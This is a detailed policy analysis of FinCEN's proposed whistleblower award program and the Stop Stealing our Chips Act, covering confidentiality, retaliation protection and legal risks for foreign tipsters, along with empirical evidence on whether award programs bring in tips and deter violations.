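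The identification requirement could exclude some of the people the Iran bulletin is aimed at. An Iranian who has fled abroad may have only an expired passport and no safe way to renew it. The proposal has no exception to the lawyer's check. FinCEN could allow expired documents when a lawyer can confirm the person's identity in another way.

The signed original is also a risk, because it connects a name to the tip. A whistleblower in China or the Gulf would be safer if a lawyer in the United States kept it, since police could search a local law office. The form lets whistleblowers give a lawyer's address in any country, so FinCEN appears to accept foreign lawyers.

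The National Whistleblower Center wants FinCEN to adopt the SEC's confidentiality rule almost word for word. That would make anonymous reporting from abroad harder, because the SEC's rule requires anyone who files anonymously to have a lawyer from the start. A clerk in Kuala Lumpur who wanted to stay anonymous would have to find a lawyer, and possibly pay one, before sending any documents. FinCEN could adopt the SEC's rules on sharing information without that requirement.

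### Who could learn the name

FinCEN could not normally disclose information that might reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity. The table sets out the main exceptions in the proposed rule.

| Who might learn the name | When |
|---|---|
| A defendant | When a US agency or foreign law enforcement authority brings a public case and has to disclose it |
| Another federal or state agency | When FinCEN decides that sharing it is necessary to enforce a covered statute |
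| Foreign law enforcement | On the same condition |
| A grand jury | When the Justice Department presents evidence that includes it |
| Potential witnesses or defendants | When investigators share evidence during a civil or criminal investigation |

Criminal trials pose the clearest risk of revealing a whistleblower's identity. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and prosecutors must turn over certain evidence that could help the defense. If prosecutors needed the Singapore clerk to testify that the reseller had falsified its invoices, the reseller's owner would learn who the clerk was. The risk is smaller when the tip only leads investigators to bank records that prove the case without a witness. Most civil cases that end in a settlement should need less disclosure.

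A company can identify a whistleblower even if nobody discloses the name. If only three employees received an internal email, the company could work out who leaked it once the email appeared in a case file. FinCEN's form lets whistleblowers mark documents that could identify them and explain why. Whistleblowers abroad have good reason to fill in that part carefully, because investigators in Washington may not know how few people had access to a file.

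FinCEN could also share names in the ways that the Privacy Act of 1974 allows. The act limits how federal agencies handle the personal records of US citizens and permanent residents, and otherwise gives only some rights to citizens of certain allied countries. A whistleblower in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could not rely on it.

The National Whistleblower Center objects most strongly to the provisions on foreign police, which it says would let FinCEN share information freely with agencies that could threaten whistleblowers. That is accurate for the contents of a tip, which FinCEN could pass on at its discretion. But FinCEN could share information that would identify the whistleblower only after deciding that sharing it was necessary.

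But FinCEN would make that decision itself, and the rule would not require it to warn the whistleblower or assess the danger. Suppose the Dubai accountant reports a company whose owner has friends in the local police. FinCEN might not know this, and might reasonably want the police to search the company's office.

Adopting the SEC's text would improve this only a little. It requires American agencies that receive a whistleblower's name to keep it confidential, but lets the SEC decide what assurances to seek from foreign agencies. An assurance from a foreign police force helps only if the force is trustworthy. A stronger rule would require the whistleblower's consent before FinCEN gives their name to authorities in their own country, except to prevent an immediate threat to life. FinCEN already proposes to allow disclosure with consent, so asking first would fit easily into its procedures.

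The Justice Department has no office for section 5323 whistleblowers and no rules on how they should file, according to the National Whistleblower Center. A foreign accountant who emails a prosecutor directly may have no clear way to file anonymously, so FinCEN's online form is the safer place to start.

### Protection from retaliation

Section 5323 bars employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for reporting violations of the covered statutes. It covers people who report to their employer or to Congress, and those who help an investigation. The protection applies whether or not the whistleblower qualifies for an award. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the US Department of Labor and in some circumstances can then sue in federal court. An employee who wins can get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation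 for other losses.

Employers cannot use a contract to make workers give up these rights. Insured banks and credit unions are exempt from the section, but other federal laws protect their staff. FinCEN would also forbid anyone to hinder a person from contacting Treasury or the Justice Department about a possible violation, and it could penalize employers that retaliate.

These protections probably don't apply outside the United States. The best-known case is *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in August 2014. Liu, a resident of Taiwan, was a compliance officer for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, the German engineering company. Liu told superiors that colleagues were making improper payments to win sales of medical equipment in China and North Korea. Siemens fired Liu, who then reported the matter to the SEC and sued under the Dodd-Frank Act's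 ban on retaliation.

The court dismissed the case. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the court found no clear sign that Congress meant this ban to apply abroad. The worker, the employer, the payments and the firing were all foreign. The only American connection was that Siemens had listed its shares in New York, which the court considered not enough.

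Liu also argued that because the SEC allowed awards to foreign residents, Congress must have expected the law to work abroad. The court did not accept that allowing awards abroad meant employment protections had to apply there too. It considered paying a foreign whistleblower much less intrusive than regulating how a foreign company treats its foreign workers. The same distinction explains how FinCEN could pay the Singapore clerk $3 million even though US law might offer no remedy for losing the job.

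Other courts have reached similar results. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects whistleblowers at public companies, did not cover an in-house lawyer at Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. Because the place of work matters more than the worker's citizenship, an American employed abroad could also lack protection.

The National Whistleblower Center tells FinCEN without qualification that international whistleblowers have no protection under American retaliation laws. Courts would probably agree, but both cases concerned other statutes. A worker could argue that section 5323 is different because money laundering and sanctions evasion are usually international. That argument would be hard to win because the ban covers retaliation by any "employer" without mentioning foreign ones, and courts do not treat general wording as a clear sign that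 a law applies abroad. Someone who works partly in the United States, or whose American manager ordered the firing from there, might have a better case.

Local law may not protect whistleblowers whom US law leaves unprotected. Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act 2010 protects people who report to Malaysian enforcement agencies, so it would not cover a tip to FinCEN. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, generally made through a company's own channels or to European authorities. In Singapore, a bank employee who gave FinCEN a customer's records without permission could face up to three years in prison under the Banking Act's secrecy rules.

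These differences matter for the 120-day wait that FinCEN proposes for compliance staff. The National Whistleblower Center wants FinCEN to waive the wait for people in countries that protect internal whistleblowers less than section 5323 does. A compliance officer like Liu does have much more to lose from telling the company first. But FinCEN would have to compare the employment laws of dozens of countries, and whistleblowers would have to guess its conclusion before filing. Waiving the wait for everyone employed outside the United States would be simpler.

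FinCEN's program offers no immunity, so foreign whistleblowers who took part in a scheme also risk prosecution. A clerk who altered invoices on a manager's orders, for example, could be eligible for an award but still be arrested after flying to the United States to testify. For anyone in that position, it would be safer to have a lawyer seek a written agreement with prosecutors before traveling.

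The program does not offer a visa or relocation either. Congress created the S visa for witnesses and informants, but a law enforcement agency has to request it and it is limited to 250 people a year, not counting family members, so most whistleblowers will have to keep living where they made the report.

### Legal risks in China

In China, the greater danger is prison. Several Chinese laws could apply to an employee who sends company documents to FinCEN, and the penalties depend partly on how the authorities classify the information.

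- Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally supply state secrets or intelligence to foreign organizations. The usual sentence is five to ten years, and especially serious cases can bring life imprisonment.
- Article 4 of the Anti-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, covers documents and data that relate to "national security and interests," even if they are not state secrets.
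- Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, in force since 2021, makes it a crime to supply trade secrets illegally to foreign organizations. The sentence is up to five years, or more in serious cases.
- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval.
- Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law imposes a similar ban on providing evidence or assistance for foreign criminal cases.

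Suppose the engineer at the state-owned company sends FinCEN a contract showing that the company secretly bought AI servers for a US-sanctioned military research institute. Chinese authorities could treat the contract as a state secret, as material related to national security or as a trade secret. Even if it were none of these, sending it to FinCEN from a server in China would probably breach the Data Security Law. Criminal charges are a far greater danger to the engineer than that breach, which by itself normally leads to fines of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for a responsible employee in serious cases.

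Article 12 of China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. The company could sue under that article, arguing that the engineer had helped the United States enforce such measures.

Breaking a Chinese secrecy law would not by itself disqualify the engineer from an award. FinCEN would exclude information obtained through a crime only if a US court found that the person who obtained it had violated federal or state criminal law. FinCEN would in effect be offering to pay for conduct that China punishes with prison, and the Mandarin translation of its Iran bulletin is aimed at readers who face this risk.

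The award could also expose the engineer. Chinese residents can normally exchange only $50,000 in foreign currency a year, and a bank would ask questions about a $3 million transfer from the US Treasury. An account in another country would avoid the transfer, but the engineer might have to leave China to use the money, and the authorities can stop people suspected of espionage from leaving.

Leaving China before filing would make arrest less likely, but some legal risk would remain because China's Criminal Law also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. Relatives who stay behind could come under pressure. The safest Chinese whistleblower is probably someone who already lives elsewhere, has no close family in China and learned the information outside the country. Some such people work at the resellers and freight companies in Southeast Asia that handle goods on their way to China, but they may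 know less about the final buyer than the engineer does.

### Foreign whistleblowers at the SEC

FinCEN has no record of paying anyone abroad, so the SEC's program provides the best evidence of whether people in other countries will report when they can earn money but cannot count on job protection. On September 22, 2014, about five weeks after the court ruled against Liu, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million, its largest up to that time, to a person living in a foreign country.

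The SEC explained in its order that the Liu decision did not prevent the payment because the award had enough of a connection to the United States. The whistleblower's information had led to a successful American case under American law. FinCEN could use the same reasoning, because it can pay only after Treasury or the Justice Department has won a case.

That was the SEC's fourth award to someone living abroad, at a time when it had made fewer than 20 awards. Foreign residents had received more than a fifth of the awards, although they had sent only a little over a tenth of the tips in the program's early years. Four awards are too few to show that foreign tips were better, but they do show that people living abroad could supply evidence that led to successful cases. By the end of fiscal year 2020, the SEC had received tips from people in about 130 foreign countries.

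The National Whistleblower Center cites the tips the SEC received from 2011 to 2021 as evidence that people outside the United States will use FinCEN's program too. They probably will, since sanctions evasion depends more on foreign banks, traders and shippers than securities fraud does. The SEC's record is a weaker guide to how many people will report from the most dangerous places, because an employee who reports a military buyer in China or a Revolutionary Guard front company in Iran may go to prison, whereas one who reports accounting fraud at a listed company in London may lose a career.

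## Evidence on whether award programs bring in tips and deter violations

Supporters of award programs usually claim that awards bring in more useful tips, that tips lead to larger penalties, and that companies break the law less often when their staff can earn money by reporting violations. Each claim needs its own evidence. If awards doubled the number of tips but investigators had no time to read them, penalties would not rise and companies would have no more reason to obey the law.

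FinCEN has paid no awards, so its program can't yet show whether awards bring in tips or deter violations. The best studies are about health-care and accounting fraud, and some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

### Whether money brings people forward

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Among the cases exposed by someone outside management, employees exposed about 17 percent and the SEC only about 7 percent. Journalists, auditors, financial analysts and industry regulators exposed many of the others.

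Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds but only 14 percent of the frauds in other industries. Health-care companies bill the government, so an employee who exposes false bills can sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of what the government recovers. Most employees in other industries lacked this incentive.

Money is the most obvious explanation for that large difference, but it may not be the only one. Many people handle false bills, and a billing clerk may notice them more easily than a software salesperson notices false accounts. Health-care companies were also a small part of the sample, so a few cases could have changed the 41 percent considerably.

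A laboratory experiment can rule out such differences between industries. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had participants play managers and employees of a firm. A manager could break the rules in a way that benefited the firm and harmed outsiders, and an employee could report it. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether others could express approval or disapproval of the employee's decision.

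In the experiment, rewards made employees significantly more likely to report. The researchers assigned the conditions, so the rewards must have caused the increase. But the participants risked small sums in a game, while a real compliance officer may risk a career. The experiment is good evidence that money can change the decision to report, but it gives little indication of how much money it would take.

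In 82 percent of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee who blew the whistle, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. The Royal United Services Institute, a UK defense and security think tank, concluded in 2024 that awards increase the number of reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

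### Whether tips lead to larger penalties

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) compared several hundred American cases from 1978 to 2012, with and without a whistleblower. After adjusting for differences between the cases, they found that a whistleblower's involvement was associated with about $93 million more in penalties for the company and $56 million more for its employees. In whistleblower cases, executives who went to prison also received sentences more than two years longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

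The comparison can't show how much of that difference whistleblowers caused, because people may be more willing to report large, flagrant frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for the size and seriousness of each case, but the data leave out some of what makes a fraud easy to punish.

The study also examines tips rather than awards. The SEC paid its first award under the Dodd-Frank program in August 2012, so almost none of these whistleblowers could have been responding to it. People who report only because of an award might bring weaker evidence than people who would have reported without one, or better evidence if the award persuades well-paid insiders who have the most to lose.

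Tips can also displace other work. *Privatizing Plaintiffs* (Nguyen and Perez, 2018) set out to test whether agencies change their own enforcement strategy when private citizens have more reason to pursue fraud. It reports that private False Claims Act suits recovered $2.5 billion of health-care spending in 2016. If an agency drops its own leads to work on whistleblowers' cases, the penalties in those cases overstate what whistleblowers added. The same could happen at OFAC, where working on tips leaves investigators less time for other cases.

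### Whether companies break the law less

A company that thinks only about money will break the law if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty, the violation is worthwhile when:

G > p × F

Suppose an exporter could make $5 million from illegal sales and would pay $20 million if caught. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $4 million, so the sales are worth the risk. If awards raise the chance to 30 percent, the expected penalty rises to $6 million and the sales are no longer worth it. Awards can deter violations this way even if nobody files a tip, as long as managers believe that somebody might.

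Deterrence is hard to measure because a program that works well leaves fewer violations to find. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used differences between state laws to address this problem. Some states already rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Employees of those companies could seek a reward before 2010, so the Dodd-Frank program changed less for them than for employees elsewhere.

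Berger and Lee compared companies where the incentive was new with companies where it was not, before and after the program began. The probability of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent in the first group relative to the second. If 5 in 100 companies would otherwise have committed fraud, about 4 would do so with the new incentive.

This is the best evidence that award programs deter violations. The method controls for changes that affected both groups equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. It can't separate the effect of the awards from that of the protections against retaliation, which Congress passed at the same time. It also depends on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have followed the same course in both groups, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

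*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) examined companies whose employees complained to the US government about financial misconduct between 2003 and 2010. After the complaints, these companies became less likely than similar companies to misstate their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

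Some of those companies might have improved anyway, since employees are most likely to complain when conduct is at its worst. The complaints also didn't depend on an award. The study supports the claim that being reported changes a company's behavior, but it doesn't show that the possibility of a report deters others.

The economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimated how much whistleblowers' suits saved Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. According to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, Leder-Luis combined Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016 with Justice Department records of whistleblower suits from 1987 to 2018, and used four groups of cases that involved similar frauds. Leder-Luis compared spending on the services in those suits with spending on similar services to estimate how much Medicare would have paid if nobody had sued. The estimated savings were about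 ten times the settlements.

The tenfold figure comes from four groups of successful cases and would probably be lower across all whistleblower suits. Medicare may also have tightened its own rules after learning of a scheme. Even so, if the estimate is even roughly right, penalties are a poor measure of a program's value, because most of the benefit comes from stopping violations.

### Objections to paying for tips

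Critics often object that awards attract worthless tips. The SEC received 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways SEC Whistleblower Annual Report* (2024). The same two people sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips in 2023. Excluding their tips, the total may have fallen slightly each year since 2022.

Two people accounted for most of the growth in SEC tips that advocates cite for 2023 and 2024, so the total number of tips is a bad measure of success. That growth doesn't show that awards make the typical tip worse, and staff can learn to recognize two prolific senders. Plausible tips that need weeks of checking take up more staff time, but these figures don't show how many there are.

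FinCEN has seen little sign so far of a large influx of tips. According to its economic analysis, it expects to spend about $1.8 million on the program in the first year of a final rule and $1.6 million in each later year, less than 1 percent of its budget. FinCEN is planning for hundreds of tips, and this spending would be far too low if the program received thousands.

Critics also worry about false accusations. A disgruntled employee could accuse an honest bank, which might then spend millions on lawyers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked for evidence that the stronger incentives in health care had produced more frivolous suits and found none. Their finding is less reassuring about tips, which cost almost nothing to send, than about suits, which cost money to bring and which a judge can dismiss.

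People have little to gain from sending false tips to FinCEN's award program. The tip form requires a declaration under penalty of perjury, and nobody receives an award unless the government wins a case. These rules will not stop someone who wants revenge rather than money, but that person could already send a false tip without an award program.

Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Someone who would have reported sanctions evasion out of conscience might hesitate if colleagues would assume they did it for money. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo tested this and found that rewards did not substantially reduce the effect of other people's approval or disapproval.

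They also found, more relevantly for sanctions, that the prospect of public judgment made people more likely to report a violation when the public could see the harm it caused, and less likely when the public could not. Most people understand why a hospital shouldn't bill for treatment it never gave. Fewer would see the harm in a shipment of machine tools to a trading company in Dubai, so someone who reports the shipment may get less approval and have more need of an award.

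*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), reports interviews with 26 people who had brought successful suits. They generally described their motives as integrity, public safety, justice or self-protection, not money. People may prefer to remember their motives that way. But even if these accounts are accurate, awards could still make a difference, because someone who acts from conscience may need money to get by after losing a job.

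Companies' main complaint is that awards give employees a reason to bypass internal reporting. Internal reports are valuable. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million of them and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements.

The available evidence suggests that most whistleblowers raise their concerns with their employer first. Of the 22 company insiders in the pharmaceutical study, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The SEC reported in 2020 that about four out of five employees who earned awards had raised their concerns internally or understood that their superiors already knew. Both figures cover only people whose cases succeeded, so they leave out anyone who skipped internal reporting and sent a useless tip.

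### Britain's change of course

The most influential official case against awards came from two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. After studying the American programs, they told Parliament in a July 2014 note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, that there was no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports.

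The regulators expected awards to be costly to run and to benefit only the few people whose tips led to successful cases. They also warned that awards could encourage malicious reports, damage internal systems and lead employees to let a fraud grow so they could earn a larger award.

The claim about evidence was already too strong when it was made, since Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published their findings four years earlier, and Berger and Lee's study has since weakened it further. The point about who benefits is still sound. An award does nothing for a whistleblower who loses a job over an accurate tip that officials don't pursue, and that person needs protection from retaliation instead.

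Britain has expanded rewards for informants, though mostly outside financial regulation. The Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, began offering 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects because of a tip, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. It modeled the scheme partly on American programs. The Financial Conduct Authority still had no award program at the end of 2025.

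### What FinCEN has received

FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, announced in May 2024 that its program had received a total of 270 tips. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Head Praises New AML*, she said that many of them were highly relevant to Treasury's priorities and that some concerned sanctions evasion by Iran and Russia. FinCEN's yearly figures are more informative about the program than this total. The table uses figures from FinCEN's proposal.

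| Calendar year | New tips | Follow-up submissions | Award applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 74 | 27 | 0 |
| 2023 | 143 | 103 | 3 |
| 2024 | 116 | 87 | 5 |
| 2025 (projected) | 120 | 88 | 4 |

FinCEN based the 2025 figures on the first three months of the year and earlier averages. Another table in the same proposal projects 135 new tips for 2025, so neither number is exact.

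New tips nearly doubled in 2023, the first full year after Congress guaranteed a minimum award and extended the program to sanctions violations. But tips had already risen sixfold the year before, when neither change was in force, and they fell by almost a fifth in 2024. The program was new and people were still learning about it, so the tip counts don't show how much of the 2023 increase came from the changes in the law and how much from growing awareness.

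Some of the tips would have reached the government anyway. FinCEN knows that about 20 percent of the tips it received through February 2025 had also gone to other federal award programs, such as the SEC's, and the actual share could be higher.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports a higher count, with 198 new "tips, complaints and referrals" evaluated in the year that ended in September 2025. Part of the difference may be because this count covers a different twelve months and includes tips that staff evaluated rather than tips received. Tips may also have risen during 2025, after FinCEN made its projection.

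FinCEN doesn't publish how many investigations its tips have started. The best indication comes from the Justice Department's Bank Integrity Unit, which prosecutes banks and other financial firms. Its head said that FinCEN tips had become the largest driver of the unit's investigations over three years, according to *FinCEN Whistleblower Tips Fueling Justice Department Cases*, an article on the news site moneylaundering.com.

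This is more meaningful than the number of tips, because prosecutors have to choose which leads to pursue, but it is one official's description and doesn't include a number of cases. The unit won $12 billion in penalties and settlements over a decade. That sum doesn't measure whistleblowers' contribution, because the decade began long before the program existed and an investigation that starts with a tip may end without charges.

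The small number of enforcement cases also limits what tips can achieve. FinCEN imposed only three civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, on TD Bank, the cash-transport company Brink's and a California card club. They totaled more than $1.3 billion, almost all of it from TD Bank. OFAC and the Justice Department bring cases too, but if total enforcement stays this low, doubling the number of tips may do little to increase penalties. Treasury would also need more investigators.

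In its economic analysis, FinCEN expects awards to bring in more tips, speed up investigations and help the government collect penalties it would otherwise miss, but it puts no dollar value on those benefits. The analysis also leaves out any increase in companies' compliance with the underlying laws. That may be reasonable, since such an effect is hard to estimate, but it means FinCEN has not tried to measure deterrence, which may be the program's largest benefit.

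### What other programs have paid

The SEC paid more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 and received about 27,000 tips, according to Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog*, which summarizes the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A year earlier it had paid $255 million to 47 people, so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million.

The SEC also issued 31 orders denying awards between April 21 and July 15, 2025, according to Swindler's *Trendlines at the CFTC and SEC Whistleblower Programs*. It later denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

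Awards more than doubled in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a post for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In August, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) had found total payments only slightly ahead of the previous year. The increase therefore probably reflects many small awards, a rush of decisions in the last weeks of the fiscal year, or both.

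Advocates for whistleblowers warn that people will stop reporting if the SEC keeps denying awards. So far the number of tips has risen, from 24,980 to about 27,000 in the year when payments fell to their lowest since 2017. But the two prolific senders make the totals unreliable, and potential whistleblowers may take years to learn that awards have shrunk. Senior insiders with lawyers might also be the first to stop reporting, which would barely change the count.

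The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) runs a smaller program that occasionally pays very large sums. In September 2026 it granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026). In November it awarded more than $11 million to 14 people who helped with a single investigation and lawsuit, bringing the total since 2014 to more than $590 million (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026).

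One person received almost $200 million of that total in October 2021. That award and the September 2026 awards account for about 60 percent of everything the agency has paid in twelve years. An award program can therefore have few results for several years and then produce a very large case. FinCEN's program will probably be just as uneven, because a few bank cases make up most of the money it collects.

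These totals show that the agencies pay awards and that whistleblowers have contributed to cases worth billions of dollars, but not how many of those cases the agencies would have won without the tips or how many whistleblowers would have come forward without the prospect of an award.

### From accounting fraud to sanctions evasion

Sanctions evasion rarely has a victim who will complain. If a seller in Ohio ships goods to a factory in Russia through a trader in Dubai, all three want the deal to stay secret, so an employee's tip may be the only inside account the government gets. Accounting fraud, by contrast, costs investors money when it is revealed, and analysts, journalists and short sellers can all gain by exposing it first.

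Medicare fraud is a closer comparison to sanctions violations than accounting fraud is. The patient often doesn't know about a false bill, and the government doesn't see it being written. Employees exposed far more of the fraud in health care than in other industries, and Leder-Luis found large savings in Medicare. These findings are a reason to expect awards to work at least as well for sanctions as for accounting fraud, provided people who know about violations can report them without ruining their lives.

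Sanctions investigators can use suspicious activity reports from banks and other firms, a source that accounting-fraud investigators largely lack. Firms filed 4.8 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN, so investigators have plenty of leads. But a bank sees less of a company's business than the company's own employees do. It may notice that a new company in Hong Kong is buying expensive electronics, while a clerk at that company knows who will receive them and which invoice is false. A bank is also unlikely to report that its own managers told staff to ignore warning signs.

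The evidence on penalties applies best to companies that the United States can punish. These include American manufacturers, banks with branches in New York and foreign companies that depend on American customers. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was founded abroad but agreed to pay $4.3 billion in November 2023. But if OFAC imposed a $20 million fine on a trading company in Dubai with two employees and a rented office, the owner could close it and open another the next week.

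Deterrence weakens for the same reason. If c is the share of the penalty that the government can expect to collect, a violation is worthwhile when:

G > p × c × F

Suppose an exporter would gain $5 million from illegal sales and be fined $20 million if caught. If the chance of being caught is 30 percent and the government always collects, the expected penalty is $6 million. If the seller is a front company and the government expects to collect only a tenth of the fine, the expected penalty falls to $600,000. Even if awards made detection certain, the expected penalty would be only $2 million, less than the gain from the sales.

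Awards are therefore more likely to deter the suppliers, banks and shippers that smugglers need than the smugglers themselves. That could still badly damage a smuggling network. If a distributor worries that its sales staff might report a suspicious order, it has more reason to ask who the final buyer is. Smugglers would have to find less careful suppliers or trust fewer people, and both would raise their costs.

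Governments that run evasion networks are even harder to deter. Iran doesn't buy drone parts to make a profit, and it will accept losses that would ruin a private company. A tip may still help Treasury sanction the buyers or stop a shipment, but penalty totals won't include that benefit.

The deterrence studies also covered American companies, whose employees usually had some legal protection from retaliation. A clerk in Dubai has less protection and may never have heard of FinCEN. Berger and Lee's estimate of 12 to 22 percent is a reasonable starting point for an American bank or manufacturer, but we have no good basis for applying it to a trading company abroad.

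Better evidence could come from FinCEN's own program. Its awards cover sanctions violations but mostly not export-control violations, so once the rule is final, researchers could compare the two before and after the first payments. The comparison would be imperfect because the same companies often commit both. It would also require FinCEN to publish how many tips led to investigations and how many of those investigations ended in penalties. So far FinCEN has published only how many tips it received and how many people applied for awards.

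## Awards for reports of diverted AI chips

A warehouse manager with proof that AI servers went to China without a license will usually get no award from FinCEN or the DOJ pilot, because neither program covers export-control violations alone. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a separate award program at BIS for such reports. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but as of early December it has not become law.

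Despite its name, the bill applies to any violation of the export controls under ECRA, not just those involving chips, so it would also reward someone who reported unlicensed sales of hard drives or machine tools.

### What the Senate bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give BIS 120 days after enactment to open the award program and a secure website for tips. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected. BIS would set the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

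A whistleblower could file anonymously, with or without a lawyer, although BIS could ask for a name before paying. Within 60 days of receiving a report, BIS would have to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. BIS would also have to send the whistleblower an update at least every 90 days. FinCEN's proposal doesn't require this of Treasury or the Justice Department. BIS could leave out of its updates anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one exists.

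Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, originally proposed tighter deadlines. As they introduced it in April 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) generally gave BIS 180 days to finish an investigation and required updates every 30 days. The Senate changed the update interval to 90 days before passing the bill, but the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), which announced the passage, still describes 30-day updates.

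The bill would forbid employers to punish whistleblowers. An employee fired for whistleblowing could sue directly in federal court, whereas section 5323 requires a complaint to the Labor Department first. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

The bill's opening provision offers awards for information that leads to a fine or a forfeiture, but the provisions on awards mention only fines and calculate the award from them. This gap could matter a great deal for chips. If agents seized $50 million in servers at a port and BIS never fined anyone, the whistleblower would get nothing, even if the seizure kept every chip out of China.

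### How the House version differs

Representatives Tom Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, introduced the House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in December 2025. The table compares its original text with the bill that the Senate passed.

| Provision | Senate bill | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | BIS may pay an award | BIS must pay an award |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | Any amount | More than $1 million |
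| Cases by other US agencies on the same tip | No provision | BIS may pay an award |
| Joint reports | Equal shares | BIS decides the shares |
| Updates | Within 90 days, then every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 days |
| Money the award fund keeps at the end of the year | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The most important difference between the bills is whether BIS must pay an award or may choose to. Under the Senate bill, the 10 percent minimum applies only if BIS decides to pay, and the bill provides no appeal. A whistleblower would have little more assurance of payment than under the DOJ pilot. The House wording is much closer to the right to payment that section 5323 gives.

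The Senate bill is better for small cases. If BIS fined a freight company $800,000, the employee who reported it could receive up to $240,000 under the Senate bill but nothing under the House one. Congress could combine the House bill's duty to pay awards with the Senate bill's lack of a threshold.

The House bill also protects more employees. The Senate bill bars retaliation against a "whistleblower," which it defines as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. An employee fired after telling only a manager might have no claim, because in 2018 the Supreme Court read a similar definition in the Dodd-Frank Act to exclude people who had reported only to their employer. The House bill expressly covers such employees, and it forbids employers to stop staff from contacting the Commerce Department.

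### Who abroad could claim an award

Both versions would allow awards to individuals who are not US citizens, but they exclude people on OFAC's main sanctions list or BIS's list of people who have lost their export privileges. The Senate bill and the original House bill also exclude individuals on the Entity List. An employee of a listed company, such as a Huawei engineer who reported an illegal chip purchase, could still qualify because the exclusion applies only to people listed by name.

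Neither version excludes any government employees except federal employees acting within their duties. A Malaysian customs officer who opened a container of smuggled servers at work could therefore claim an award from BIS, but would be ineligible under FinCEN's proposal. Such an award would carry the diplomatic risk that worries FinCEN, because BIS needs foreign governments' cooperation to check where goods end up. The Senate bill would let BIS decline to pay, but the House bill would give it little discretion to do so.

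Compliance officers and internal auditors would usually have to wait 120 days after reporting a violation inside the company before going to BIS. They could go sooner if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm." The financial exception makes little sense for export controls, because a compliance officer who saw AI servers leaving for a Chinese military laboratory might have no financial harm to point to. Congress could replace the phrase with harm to national security, which is already a reason to skip the wait under the DOJ pilot.

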